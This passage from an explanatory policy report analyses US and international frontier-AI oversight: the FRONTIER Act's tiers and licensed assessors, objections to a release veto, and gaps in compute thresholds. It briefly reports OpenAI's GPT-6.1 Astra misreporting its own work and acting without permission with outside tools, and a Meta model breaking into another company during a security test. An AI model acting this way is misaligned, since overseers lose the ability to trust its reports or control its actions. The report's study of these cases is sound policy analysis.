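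A ten-month review would also outlast the lead of four to seven months that closed models have over open ones. By the time an American regulator approved a hosted model, anyone might be able to download a foreign one with similar abilities. An AI regulator would need to finish reviews in weeks, and would have to cover open models from abroad to protect anyone for long.

Medicines also stay much the same after approval, whereas developers constantly change hosted models. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 with a new classifier, the underlying model was the same but the product's behaviour had changed. Requiring a new approval for every such change would delay safety fixes along with other updates. The FDA has partly addressed this problem for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can get a plan for future changes approved in advance, then make those changes without applying again. A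 frontier AI regulator could approve tighter safeguards this way and reserve full review for new capabilities.

Published weights are closer to a fixed product, because the regulator can test the same file that the public will download. But users can retrain that file, so the regulator itself would have to try removing the safeguards before deciding whether to approve the release.

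## The case for licensed private assessors supervised by government: the FRONTIER Act

An agency that approved frontier models would need staff who can strip out a model's safeguards, look for dangers that have no accepted test, and finish within weeks. Governments struggle to hire such people because AI companies pay them far more. Supporters of licensed private assessors want a public body to decide how much risk is tolerable and private specialists to judge whether a company meets that standard. The government would license these specialists and bar those who did the job badly.

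Elected officials ought to decide how much danger the public should bear, because that is a political question. Whether a particular filter will stop a determined attacker from getting help with a virus is a technical question whose answer may change within months, so a regulation that prescribed the filter would soon be out of date. A private firm can rewrite its tests in a week, pay market salaries and copy a better method from a competitor. If private firms did the testing, the government would need only enough experts to supervise a few assessors.

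In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argue that the government should set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, while the government would monitor their results and could withdraw a licence.

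Companies may choose the most lenient regulator, so the scheme depends on officials noticing which regulators are lenient. For self-driving cars, they could compare crashes per million miles, and a lax regulator's clients would soon have a noticeably higher crash rate. Officials cannot wait for similar data on engineered epidemics, because the first one might be the catastrophe that regulation was supposed to prevent.

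The nonprofit Fathom promotes a version of the idea under the name independent verification organization (IVO). Fathom's opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, mentions bills, studies and pilot projects "from California to Connecticut". The first federal bill to adopt it is the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026.

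### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would establish an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the detailed rules, receive companies' reports and license IVOs. The Act would group developers into tiers by size, with each tier adding duties to those of the tier below.

| Tier | Which companies it covers | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
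| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; register each year; hire an outside firm for an annual compliance audit |
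| Very large frontier developer | Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period | Retain a licensed IVO |

The incident-reporting rule is broader than the state laws' because it covers any loss of control of a model, even if nobody gets hurt. It would probably have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. Representative Erin Houchin, a sponsor, cited that incident when she introduced the bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

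In the compliance audit for large developers, the auditor checks whether a company has kept the promises in its own framework. The auditor describes any serious departures, gives the company's reasons for them, and examines its internal controls. As with the audits Illinois will require from 2028, the auditor does not have to say whether the promises are strict enough.

### What an IVO would judge

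An IVO would judge a very large developer's framework itself as well as the company's compliance with it. It would examine the framework, management, monitoring and safeguards, including those for models used only internally, and decide whether they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. None of the three state laws sets a standard like this.

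The standard is hard to apply, however. Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $200 billion in benefits and thinks it could cause a $5 trillion disaster. If the chance of disaster is 2 percent, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model passes. At 5 percent, the expected loss is $250 billion and it fails. Nobody can currently tell these two probabilities apart with any confidence. The test also lets a more useful model carry more risk, even though the people who would die in an epidemic may not profit from the model.

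At least every six months, the IVO would send the same report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time. The company would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it will fix any faults, and the IVO would have another week to say whether the fixes are adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would have to send its response to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the report. If a new model or new evidence overturned an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to issue a supplementary report within seven days of reaching that conclusion. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example before a major launch.

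An IVO could not block a release. Suppose it reports that a company's safeguards against biological weapons are inadequate, and the company plans to launch a new model two months later. The company could be fined up to $1 million a day for withholding records or failing to respond. But the bill does not clearly penalise a company that responds, is told its fixes are inadequate and launches anyway. The Under Secretary might close this gap through the licensing regulations, which must specify when corrective action is mandatory.

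### The emergency power

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary could also act without a referral.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, this means the risk has to be present, but the catastrophe may be years away. A Secretary who read it this way could stop the March launch in the example, while one who took "imminent" in its everyday sense might do nothing until somebody was about to use the model in an attack.

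The Secretary could start with a provisional order, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. The order would last at most 45 days. The company could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence and disclose the information behind the order. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with new findings. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

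The federal district court in Washington could overturn a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful. Before issuing a final order, the Secretary could delay a launch by up to 45 days with a provisional order, which courts could review during that time only on constitutional grounds. That is longer than the 18 days Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable, but Anthropic had no right to a hearing in June and no guarantee that the restriction would ever end.

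The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to stop an order issued any other way. This may not have prevented the action against Anthropic, because the department could argue that Lutnick's stated ground, diversion to foreign military intelligence, is different from imminent catastrophic risk. A court would then have to decide whether fear of a catastrophic cyberattack was a substantial part of the real reason for the action.

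An order would cover modified versions of a model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. It would not bind others who had already downloaded published weights.

### How the bill changed between June and July

In June, the same two lead sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, had released a much longer discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Under that draft, CAISI, the government's existing testing body, would have licensed the IVOs. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, CAISI would have received a firm legal basis, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, and permission to pay technical experts more than the normal government scale. Every developer with over $500 million in revenue would have needed an IVO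 to check its compliance and the adequacy of its framework. The draft also protected whistleblowers but contained no emergency power.

The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISI. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill establishes the Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions. The Commerce Secretary alone would appoint this official, whereas the president nominates the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. The bill authorises no budget and no special hiring powers, and its only fee covers the cost of registering large developers. Yet the new office would have 180 days to write the rules on frameworks, IVOs and which changes to a model count as substantial. Congress could fix these gaps with a few extra pages, but as written the plan relies on close supervision by an office that might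 have hardly any staff.

The sponsors also narrowed the preemption clause. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states had signed a letter against the June draft's three-year override of state laws on model development. The FRONTIER Act would displace only those state rules on catastrophic risk that cover disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. States could still enforce general laws like those California is using against OpenAI. Their attorneys general could also choose to receive companies' reports and sue under the federal act.

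The new clause is harsher in one respect, because it has no expiry date. It would also take effect immediately, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks and get their first audits. California might therefore lose the power to enforce its framework rules up to a year before the federal ones applied.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had called the June draft "net-negative as written", but he described the new bill, the FRONTIER Act, as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who quotes both remarks, also supports the new bill.

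The FRONTIER Act has made little progress in Congress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and lists no further action as of early September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act had not become law by December 2026 and, like the other pending bills, will lapse if Congress does not pass it by the end of the session.

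### Companies that escape the top tier

A company would need an IVO only if it exceeded both the revenue and spending thresholds. King, who thinks highly of the bill, calls this a loophole, because a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before it sells anything.

Such a company would fall into a lower tier than King suggests. With $12 billion in spending and $40 million in revenue, it would not qualify for the large tier either, so it would need neither a safety framework nor an audit. It would only have to publish a report on each new model and disclose incidents. A laboratory with no customers that trained a very dangerous model and used it only internally might have the least supervision.

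King would apply the top tier to any company that crossed either threshold. The amendment would be easy and would add few companies, since hardly any can spend $10 billion on AI. The Under Secretary could not make the change by regulation, because the bill allows the thresholds to be raised but not lowered that way.

### Developers choose and pay their assessors

Each very large developer would choose and pay its own IVO, which is a harder problem to fix. King expects competition to reward good work, since no developer wants an assessor with a reputation for being slow or incompetent, or one that charges more. But those are the qualities a customer cares about, and a developer has little reason to pay extra for an assessor more likely to find its safeguards inadequate.

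The problem is worse because only a handful of companies would fall into the top tier, so an IVO might depend on one or two of them for most of its income. An accountant who loses a difficult client can find another, but an IVO that lost a client this way might have to close.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it can matter how auditors are paid. Factories in the state had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly selected some factories for a new system. The researchers assigned these factories an auditor, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the old system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Those under the new system were about 80 percent less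 likely to report a false pass, and their factories cut pollution. Measuring smoke is much easier than judging a safety framework, so an IVO would have even more room to shade its conclusions.

The FRONTIER Act partly protects against this. A compliance auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The bill leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest largely to the Under Secretary's regulations, although an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry to get a licence. That requirement may be hard to reconcile with King's hope that engineers from the major AI companies will staff these firms, since those engineers may still own shares in their former employers.

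The main threat to a lenient IVO is the loss of its licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke it if models the IVO had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the failure and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. An IVO would therefore have good reason to put its doubts in writing. Lawsuits would be a much smaller threat, because the bill makes IVOs immune from claims over a catastrophe unless victims prove by clear and convincing evidence that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Few firms might take the work without some immunity, but this version would protect even a grossly careless one.

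Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that it lacks truly independent verification and records made as events happen. In the year before the energy company Enron collapsed, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from consulting for it than from auditing it. Congress responded in 2002 by restricting such consulting and creating a public board to inspect auditors. Companies still pay their own auditors, so this arrangement can work, but the board that inspects those auditors has hundreds of staff and dedicated funding.

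### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how delegated safety checks can fail. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on Boeing's aircraft on the agency's behalf. For the 737 MAX, Boeing added software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing later made the software much more powerful, and important FAA officials did not learn of the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

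The House Transportation Committee's *Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that some of the employees acting for the FAA had known about safety problems and not passed them on. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39 percent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software, but the agency let it keep flying.

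Supporters of IVOs have a good reply to part of this. Boeing's certifiers worked for Boeing, which controlled their pay and promotion. An IVO would be a separate company with a licence to protect, and would send its findings directly to the government. Supporters can also point out that delegation can coexist with a very good safety record, since the United States went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a major airliner crash while the FAA delegated a great deal of work.

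The reply doesn't address the FAA's own failures. The agency had delegated so much that its engineers were poorly placed to notice what Boeing had left out. When they had an alarming estimate, their superiors chose a milder response than grounding the aircraft. An Under Secretary with no budget would be even less able to question an IVO's report. The Commerce Secretary, who alone could issue an emergency order, might have commercial or political reasons to wait.

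### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two companies have begun to admit outside assessors, though no law requires it. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

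OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

METR has shown that an outside assessor with good access can publish unwelcome conclusions. Anthropic had claimed in a risk report that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. In its October review of the report, METR said its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently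 ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

A compliance audit might have missed all of this, since a company can follow its framework fully while its methods are too weak to detect the danger. The review therefore supports the FRONTIER Act's decision to have IVOs judge whether a framework is adequate. It is weaker evidence that IVOs would be equally frank. METR said in 2025 that it did not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, whereas an IVO would depend on its clients' fees.

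The review also shows why it matters who controls redactions. Some examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers could see that conclusion but not the examples behind it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would still redact the published report, but it would have to explain each redaction, and the Under Secretary could review any that seemed excessive. More importantly, the government would receive the full report. At present, Anthropic and OpenAI decide how much their assessors may see, and no law stops either company from ending the arrangement after a bad review.

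METR works inside both companies, which suggests that few organisations can do this job. The bill would require Congress's audit office to report every year on the number and independence of IVOs, evidently because its drafters worried that there would be too few. If only two or three firms qualified, revoking one licence could leave several of the largest developers without an assessor, and an Under Secretary might tolerate mediocre work to avoid that.

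## The case against any public veto over releases

The FRONTIER Act would leave most judgements to private assessors but let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model in an emergency. Opponents of a public veto would give no official that power. They are mostly free-market and civil-liberties groups, and many accept that frontier models can be dangerous. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro (2026) calls the fears about hacking legitimate but government approval "the wrong response". Criminals already exploit unpatched software and outdated systems without advanced AI, so Castro would rather repair those systems than hold back the models.

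### How much review the opponents accept

Some people in the industry resisted even voluntary review. President Trump was due to sign an order on it in May 2026, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it, with some executives already flying to Washington. Lawfare reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called Trump that morning, reportedly to pass on industry concerns. Trump said he didn't want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a slimmer order in June.

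Most published criticism is directed at making vetting mandatory. Lyons (2026) argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that mandatory vetting would do little for security and would considerably harm competition. Castro and Loesel, of the James Madison Institute, want CAISI to keep testing models by agreement, and Castro would give it more money.

*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) proposes a voluntary test two or three weeks before a model's general release and describes how it could work under existing law. If a model threatened local election systems, for example, CAISI would warn CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, which could pay for emergency help from its Cyber Response and Recovery Fund. CISA could use the fund only if its director found that a specific significant incident was likely to occur imminently. Ball and Frazier think the mass release of a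 strong hacking model would probably qualify, but that is a generous reading when nobody has yet misused the model.

Other critics want legislation. Dean Ball's essay *What Should Be Done*, which called the June review involuntary preapproval, recommends licensed private auditors for the largest developers. Ball disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, asks Congress for a regime that covers only significant risks and subjects regulators to constitutional checks, which is close to what some supporters of a narrow veto want.

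### Political use of the power

An administration that can block a model's release can keep the developer from earning revenue from it, so it can demand concessions. Loesel expects these demands to drift from safety to politics. One official might ask for guardrails against cyber weapons, and a later one might ask a company to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy on X". Loesel cites China, where algorithm registration began in 2022 as a light requirement that applied after launch. But China's government had already censored the internet for decades, so its record is weak evidence that an American regulator would go the same way.

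Castro gives the example of Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. Officials would have had far more leverage if they could have held up all its commercial releases.

The Fable 5 shutdown complicates this argument, because the government took the model offline without any statutory veto. Londoño concludes that the informal system is worse than an "FDA for AI", because an agency would have to publish its reasons and allow appeals. Americans for Responsible Innovation also condemned the order, but said the government must be able to block models in extraordinary situations if it can insulate those decisions from "impulse and political favoritism". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the order arbitrary but argued that private companies should not decide what risks society bears.

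The danger of political abuse is a good reason to bind officials with published criteria, deadlines and judicial review. It supports having no veto only if Congress also restricts the powers officials already have. The Cato Institute recognises this and wants Congress to limit the use of export controls, tariffs and emergency declarations against AI developers.

### Prior restraint and computer code

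The First Amendment forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech, and American courts are most hostile to prior restraint, which means requiring official permission before someone may speak. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court held that officials can almost never stop a newspaper from printing a story, even though a person can sue over a false one after it appears. In 1971 the Court let newspapers go on printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a restraint.

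Whether the First Amendment protects AI models depends on whether they count as speech. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, gives two reasons to think their outputs do: Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and developers make expressive choices when they select training data and design guardrails. The second reason relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a platform's curation of posts as expression. But in a concurrence, Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted that the same would hold if a company handed those decisions to an AI tool.

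The closest software precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, needed an export licence to publish the source code of an encryption program online. An appeals panel ruled in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court decided. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code.

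*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) helps the government more. The judges accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. The government could use the same argument to defend a rule triggered by a model's ability to break into computers. The *Bernstein* reasoning also fits weights poorly, because that panel stressed that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, and nobody reads billions of numerical weights that way.

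Courts have said little about whether AI output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, though she let the company invoke its users' right to receive information. The parties later settled, so no appeals court ruled on the question. Conservatives disagree about it too. The America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* addresses whether the amendment protects chatbot conversations with children at all.

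Even if models are speech, courts might uphold a narrow veto. In 1979 a judge barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, and a veto over a model could fail the same way if others can release a similar one. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed the licensing of films only if the censor acted quickly and went to court to justify a ban. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional orders would instead require the company to sue, so a judge who applied *Freedman* might reject them.

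A veto limited to hacking and weapons skills, with a short deadline and a prompt hearing, has a reasonable chance of surviving in court, but one that let officials examine a model's opinions would have almost no chance. Civil-liberties groups also worry about pressure short of a veto. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, argues that vague rules lead developers to suppress lawful answers to be safe. Disclosure laws also face a challenge, and *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes California as an early test case.

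### What delay costs, and to whom

Ball argues that a developer earns back much of a frontier model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and prices fall. Each week of review would then cut into that period. This is less of a problem if every American developer has to wait, say, 30 days, because each model and the ones that overtake it would all come out a month later, leaving the earning period about as long as before, though foreign companies that don't have to wait would gain.

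Uncertainty may do more harm than a fixed wait. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), the June shutdown gave foreign customers a reason not to build their future on American AI. Ball adds that the industry is paying for its data centres on the assumption that it can sell worldwide, not only to a hundred companies that officials have approved.

Delay also affects people who defend computer systems. The Foundation for American Innovation considers access to frontier models necessary for cyber defence, and a small utility that is not a trusted partner cannot use a model before its general release. But general release gives attackers access on the same day. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, told a panel that attackers would have a unique advantage in the near term, Axios reports. If Mandia is right, a few weeks of restricted access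 could help defenders overall, provided that the partners include enough of the organisations attackers are likely to target.

Ball also objects to restricted access because developers learn which guardrails work from large numbers of real users, and because reserving a model for a few powerful institutions gives them more power.

The harm to patients depends on how long a release is delayed. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* warns that drug approval gives very risk-averse officials too much power over Americans' lives. Castro notes that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. A wait that long could hold up medical research. But the June framework allows 30 days, which adds little to the decade or so that a new medicine usually needs. Of the American proposals so far, only the Sanders–Casar pause seems likely to last for years.

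A veto over release may also miss risks that don't depend on release. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, in an article republished by Encode, said that many of the most concerning risks come from how companies use models internally, and that barriers to release would keep outsiders from examining the models for longer. Security-test incidents over the summer support this. MacRumors (2026) reports that a Meta model broke into another company during a security test, as models from OpenAI and Anthropic also did.

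### Foreign open-weight models

Castro argues that restricting American developers would do little to stop determined criminals, because they can download foreign models. Castro does not measure how good those models are, but UK AISI estimates that leading open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months at hacking.

If Washington blocked an American model in January because of its hacking skills, then on that estimate anyone could download something comparable between May and August. If the block lasted longer, criminals would have the capability while law-abiding Americans lacked the hosted version. The estimate covers only hacking and could change quickly, and there is no equally good public figure for biological weapons.

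Defenders can still use that time to fix their systems. Blocking a release might even lengthen the lag a little, since foreign laboratories cannot train their models on the answers of a model they cannot query. The government could also forbid American cloud companies from hosting a dangerous foreign model, although that would not affect copies on private machines. Foreign models are therefore a strong argument against a permanent national veto but a much weaker one against a short hold. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue similarly in Lawfare that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, but that the United States can regulate AI at home without stifling competition.

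Advocates of open weights go further and regard wide availability as a protection. In October 2023, Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and other researchers signed a statement organised by Mozilla, which argued that openness lets more people find faults and keeps a few companies from controlling the technology. The argument about finding faults is persuasive when users can patch them, but less so in biology, where finding a way to make a pathogen doesn't provide a vaccine.

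### Liability, insurance and existing law

Without a veto, the law would mostly act after something goes wrong. Ball defends this on democratic principle, telling the interviewer Wiblin that government is "sort of meant to be reactive". Breaking into a bank with an AI model is the same offence as doing it by hand. Coleman (2026) told Kentucky legislators that other laws also already apply, including those on defamation, fraud, consumer protection and discrimination. California's suit against OpenAI relies on such general laws.

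Liability would also put pressure on developers through insurers. A company that might have to pay for damage caused by its model would want insurance, and an insurer could charge more, or refuse cover, if the company's tests were poor. Ball suggests that developers certified by private auditors might receive some protection from lawsuits, while those without a certificate would struggle to find insurance or large corporate customers.

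Replacing a veto with liability conflicts with the claim that models are speech. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and the court refused to hold the publisher liable. If judges treated a chatbot's answers like that book, victims of bad advice would often lose. Opponents of a veto who prefer liability therefore have reason to hope that courts give AI output less than full speech protection.

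Catastrophes are a more serious difficulty, because the threat of a lawsuit stops growing once the damage exceeds what the company owns, and insurers limit their cover. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial remedy, in which courts would add punitive damages when a smaller accident showed that a company had risked a much larger one. The company would then pay for some of that risk before the larger accident happened. This works only if a smaller accident comes first and a jury can estimate the risk of the larger one.

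Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128 people. Regulating in response to disasters has worked tolerably well in aviation because no single crash could kill millions.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

The best evidence for self-restraint came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less consistently honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to press ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. There is no public sign that any government ordered the decision.

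OpenAI was applying its own standards, which do not always stop a launch. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had placed the earlier GPT-6 Astra in the company's "Critical" category for hacking, making it the first model in that category. The model therefore needed stronger safeguards before release, and OpenAI launched it that month. The company's staff let a more dangerous capability through with safeguards, then rejected a successor they considered unreliable. A regulator might have made both choices, but outsiders have to take the company's word that the evidence supported them.

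The circumstances also made it easier for OpenAI to hold the model back. A model that misleads customers about its work is a poor product, so safety and commercial interest both favored restraint. They would diverge more if a model served its customers well but could help a stranger make a pathogen. OpenAI also had newer models to sell, since it had released GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The company was under unusual scrutiny after the attack on Hugging Face, and officials in California and Brussels were asking questions. Even so, it confirmed its decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

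A developer under less scrutiny might have released the model, and the public might never have learned of the test results. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports a claim by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that SpaceXAI may have broken California's transparency law around the release of Grok 4.5, a model apparently only months behind the frontier. The allegation concerns paperwork rather than a dangerous launch, but it gives some reason for concern. Self-restraint protects the public only if every developer near the frontier practises it, and each one that holds a model back gives less careful rivals time to win its customers.

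## Which bodies have a say over a given release: thresholds, overlaps and a worked case

OpenAI voluntarily shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A developer that goes ahead with a launch may have to deal at the same time with an American intelligence agency, the Commerce Department, three state governments and the European Commission. Whether each body has a say depends on its rules for which models it covers.

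### What brings a model within each body's reach

Training compute is the most common trigger, though the thresholds differ tenfold. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, while the three American state laws, South Korea's act and the FRONTIER Act start at 10^26. The American laws then sort developers by size. The state laws use annual revenue, and the FRONTIER Act uses total revenue and development spending over three years.

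The other triggers do not depend on compute. The June executive order relies on a classified test of hacking skill. China's filing rule covers services that are open to the public and could sway opinion. CAISI and UK AISI test whatever a developer agrees to submit, and the Commerce Department's export-control letters have no numerical threshold.

| Body | Trigger | Legal force | Power to stop a release |
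|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and partner agencies (US) | Classified hacking score | Voluntary | None on paper, though OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
| Commerce Department (US) | The Secretary's judgement that foreign access is a security risk | Binding letter on a disputed legal basis | Yes, as with Fable 5 |
| CAISI (US) | Developer's agreement, or public weights | Voluntary | None |
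| UK AISI | Developer's agreement, or public weights | Voluntary | None |
| European Commission and its AI Office | 10^25 operations, or designation | Statute, with fines up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, for a suspected breach, but untested |
| California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services | 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Statute, with penalties up to $1 million per violation | None, unless a judge orders it under a general law |
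| New York's Attorney General and frontier AI office | As in California, from January 2027 | Statute, with penalties up to $3 million for repeat violations | As in California |
| Illinois's Attorney General | As in California, from January 2027 | Statute, with penalties up to $3 million for repeat violations | As in California |
| South Korea's science ministry | 10^26 operations | Statute, with very small fines | No veto, but it can order a company to stop a violation |
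| Cyberspace Administration of China | Public service that could influence opinion | Compulsory filing | Yes for hosted services, not for published weights |
| Commerce Department under the FRONTIER Act | 10^26 operations | Bill, not in force | Would be able to suspend a model for 45 days, then 90 |

### The models that a compute threshold misses

Legislators chose 10^26 operations because they expected the most capable models to need more than that to train. But on 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer.

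The main reason is better algorithms. The research group Epoch AI measures how better software reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the disclosure by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without a single training run above 10^26. Compute would still matter for experiments and for generating training data, but a threshold on one model's training run would no longer be a good measure of the developer's compute use.

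A Claude model trained with 7×10^25 operations falls outside the laws of California, New York, Illinois and South Korea. It would also fall outside the FRONTIER Act and Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. The EU's rules easily cover it, and the Sanders–Casar bill would too. Anthropic is still a "frontier developer" under the state laws if it has ever trained a model above their threshold, but those laws require a release report only for those models.

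Counting later training doesn't bring these models back within scope. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act counts any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning along with the original training run, and SB 53 uses almost the same words. But backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic's figure already includes that later training.

The method of counting matters more when one company builds on another's model. Suppose a firm takes an open model trained with 9×10^25 operations and uses another 2×10^25 to improve it. Under the American wording, the total is 1.1×10^26, so the improved model crosses the threshold. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the firm takes on a model developer's duties only if its own training used more than a third of the original compute. The firm used about 22 percent, so it doesn't take on those duties.

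Distillation exposes a larger gap. A company could train a huge model for internal use, then train a small one on its answers with 5×10^25 operations. The small model would probably fall outside the American laws, because they count training applied to "a preceding foundation model", which fits a modified model better than a new one trained on another's output. Its own training would be enough to pass the EU act's threshold of 10^25 operations, and the act's recitals also count the compute used to generate synthetic training data. New York's legislature tried to address the problem in June 2025 by expressly covering some distilled models, before amendments in March 2026 brought the law close to California's.

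The state laws' 10^26 threshold may still cover the strongest Claude models, though not those just behind them. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" models, so Mythos and Fable could have used more than 10^26 operations. He also describes how this coverage could soon change. If Fable 5 needed 3×10^26 operations, and new methods cut the requirement to a third, a developer could now build an equally capable model with 10^26. Those figures are guesses, but another modest improvement would put such a model below the threshold.

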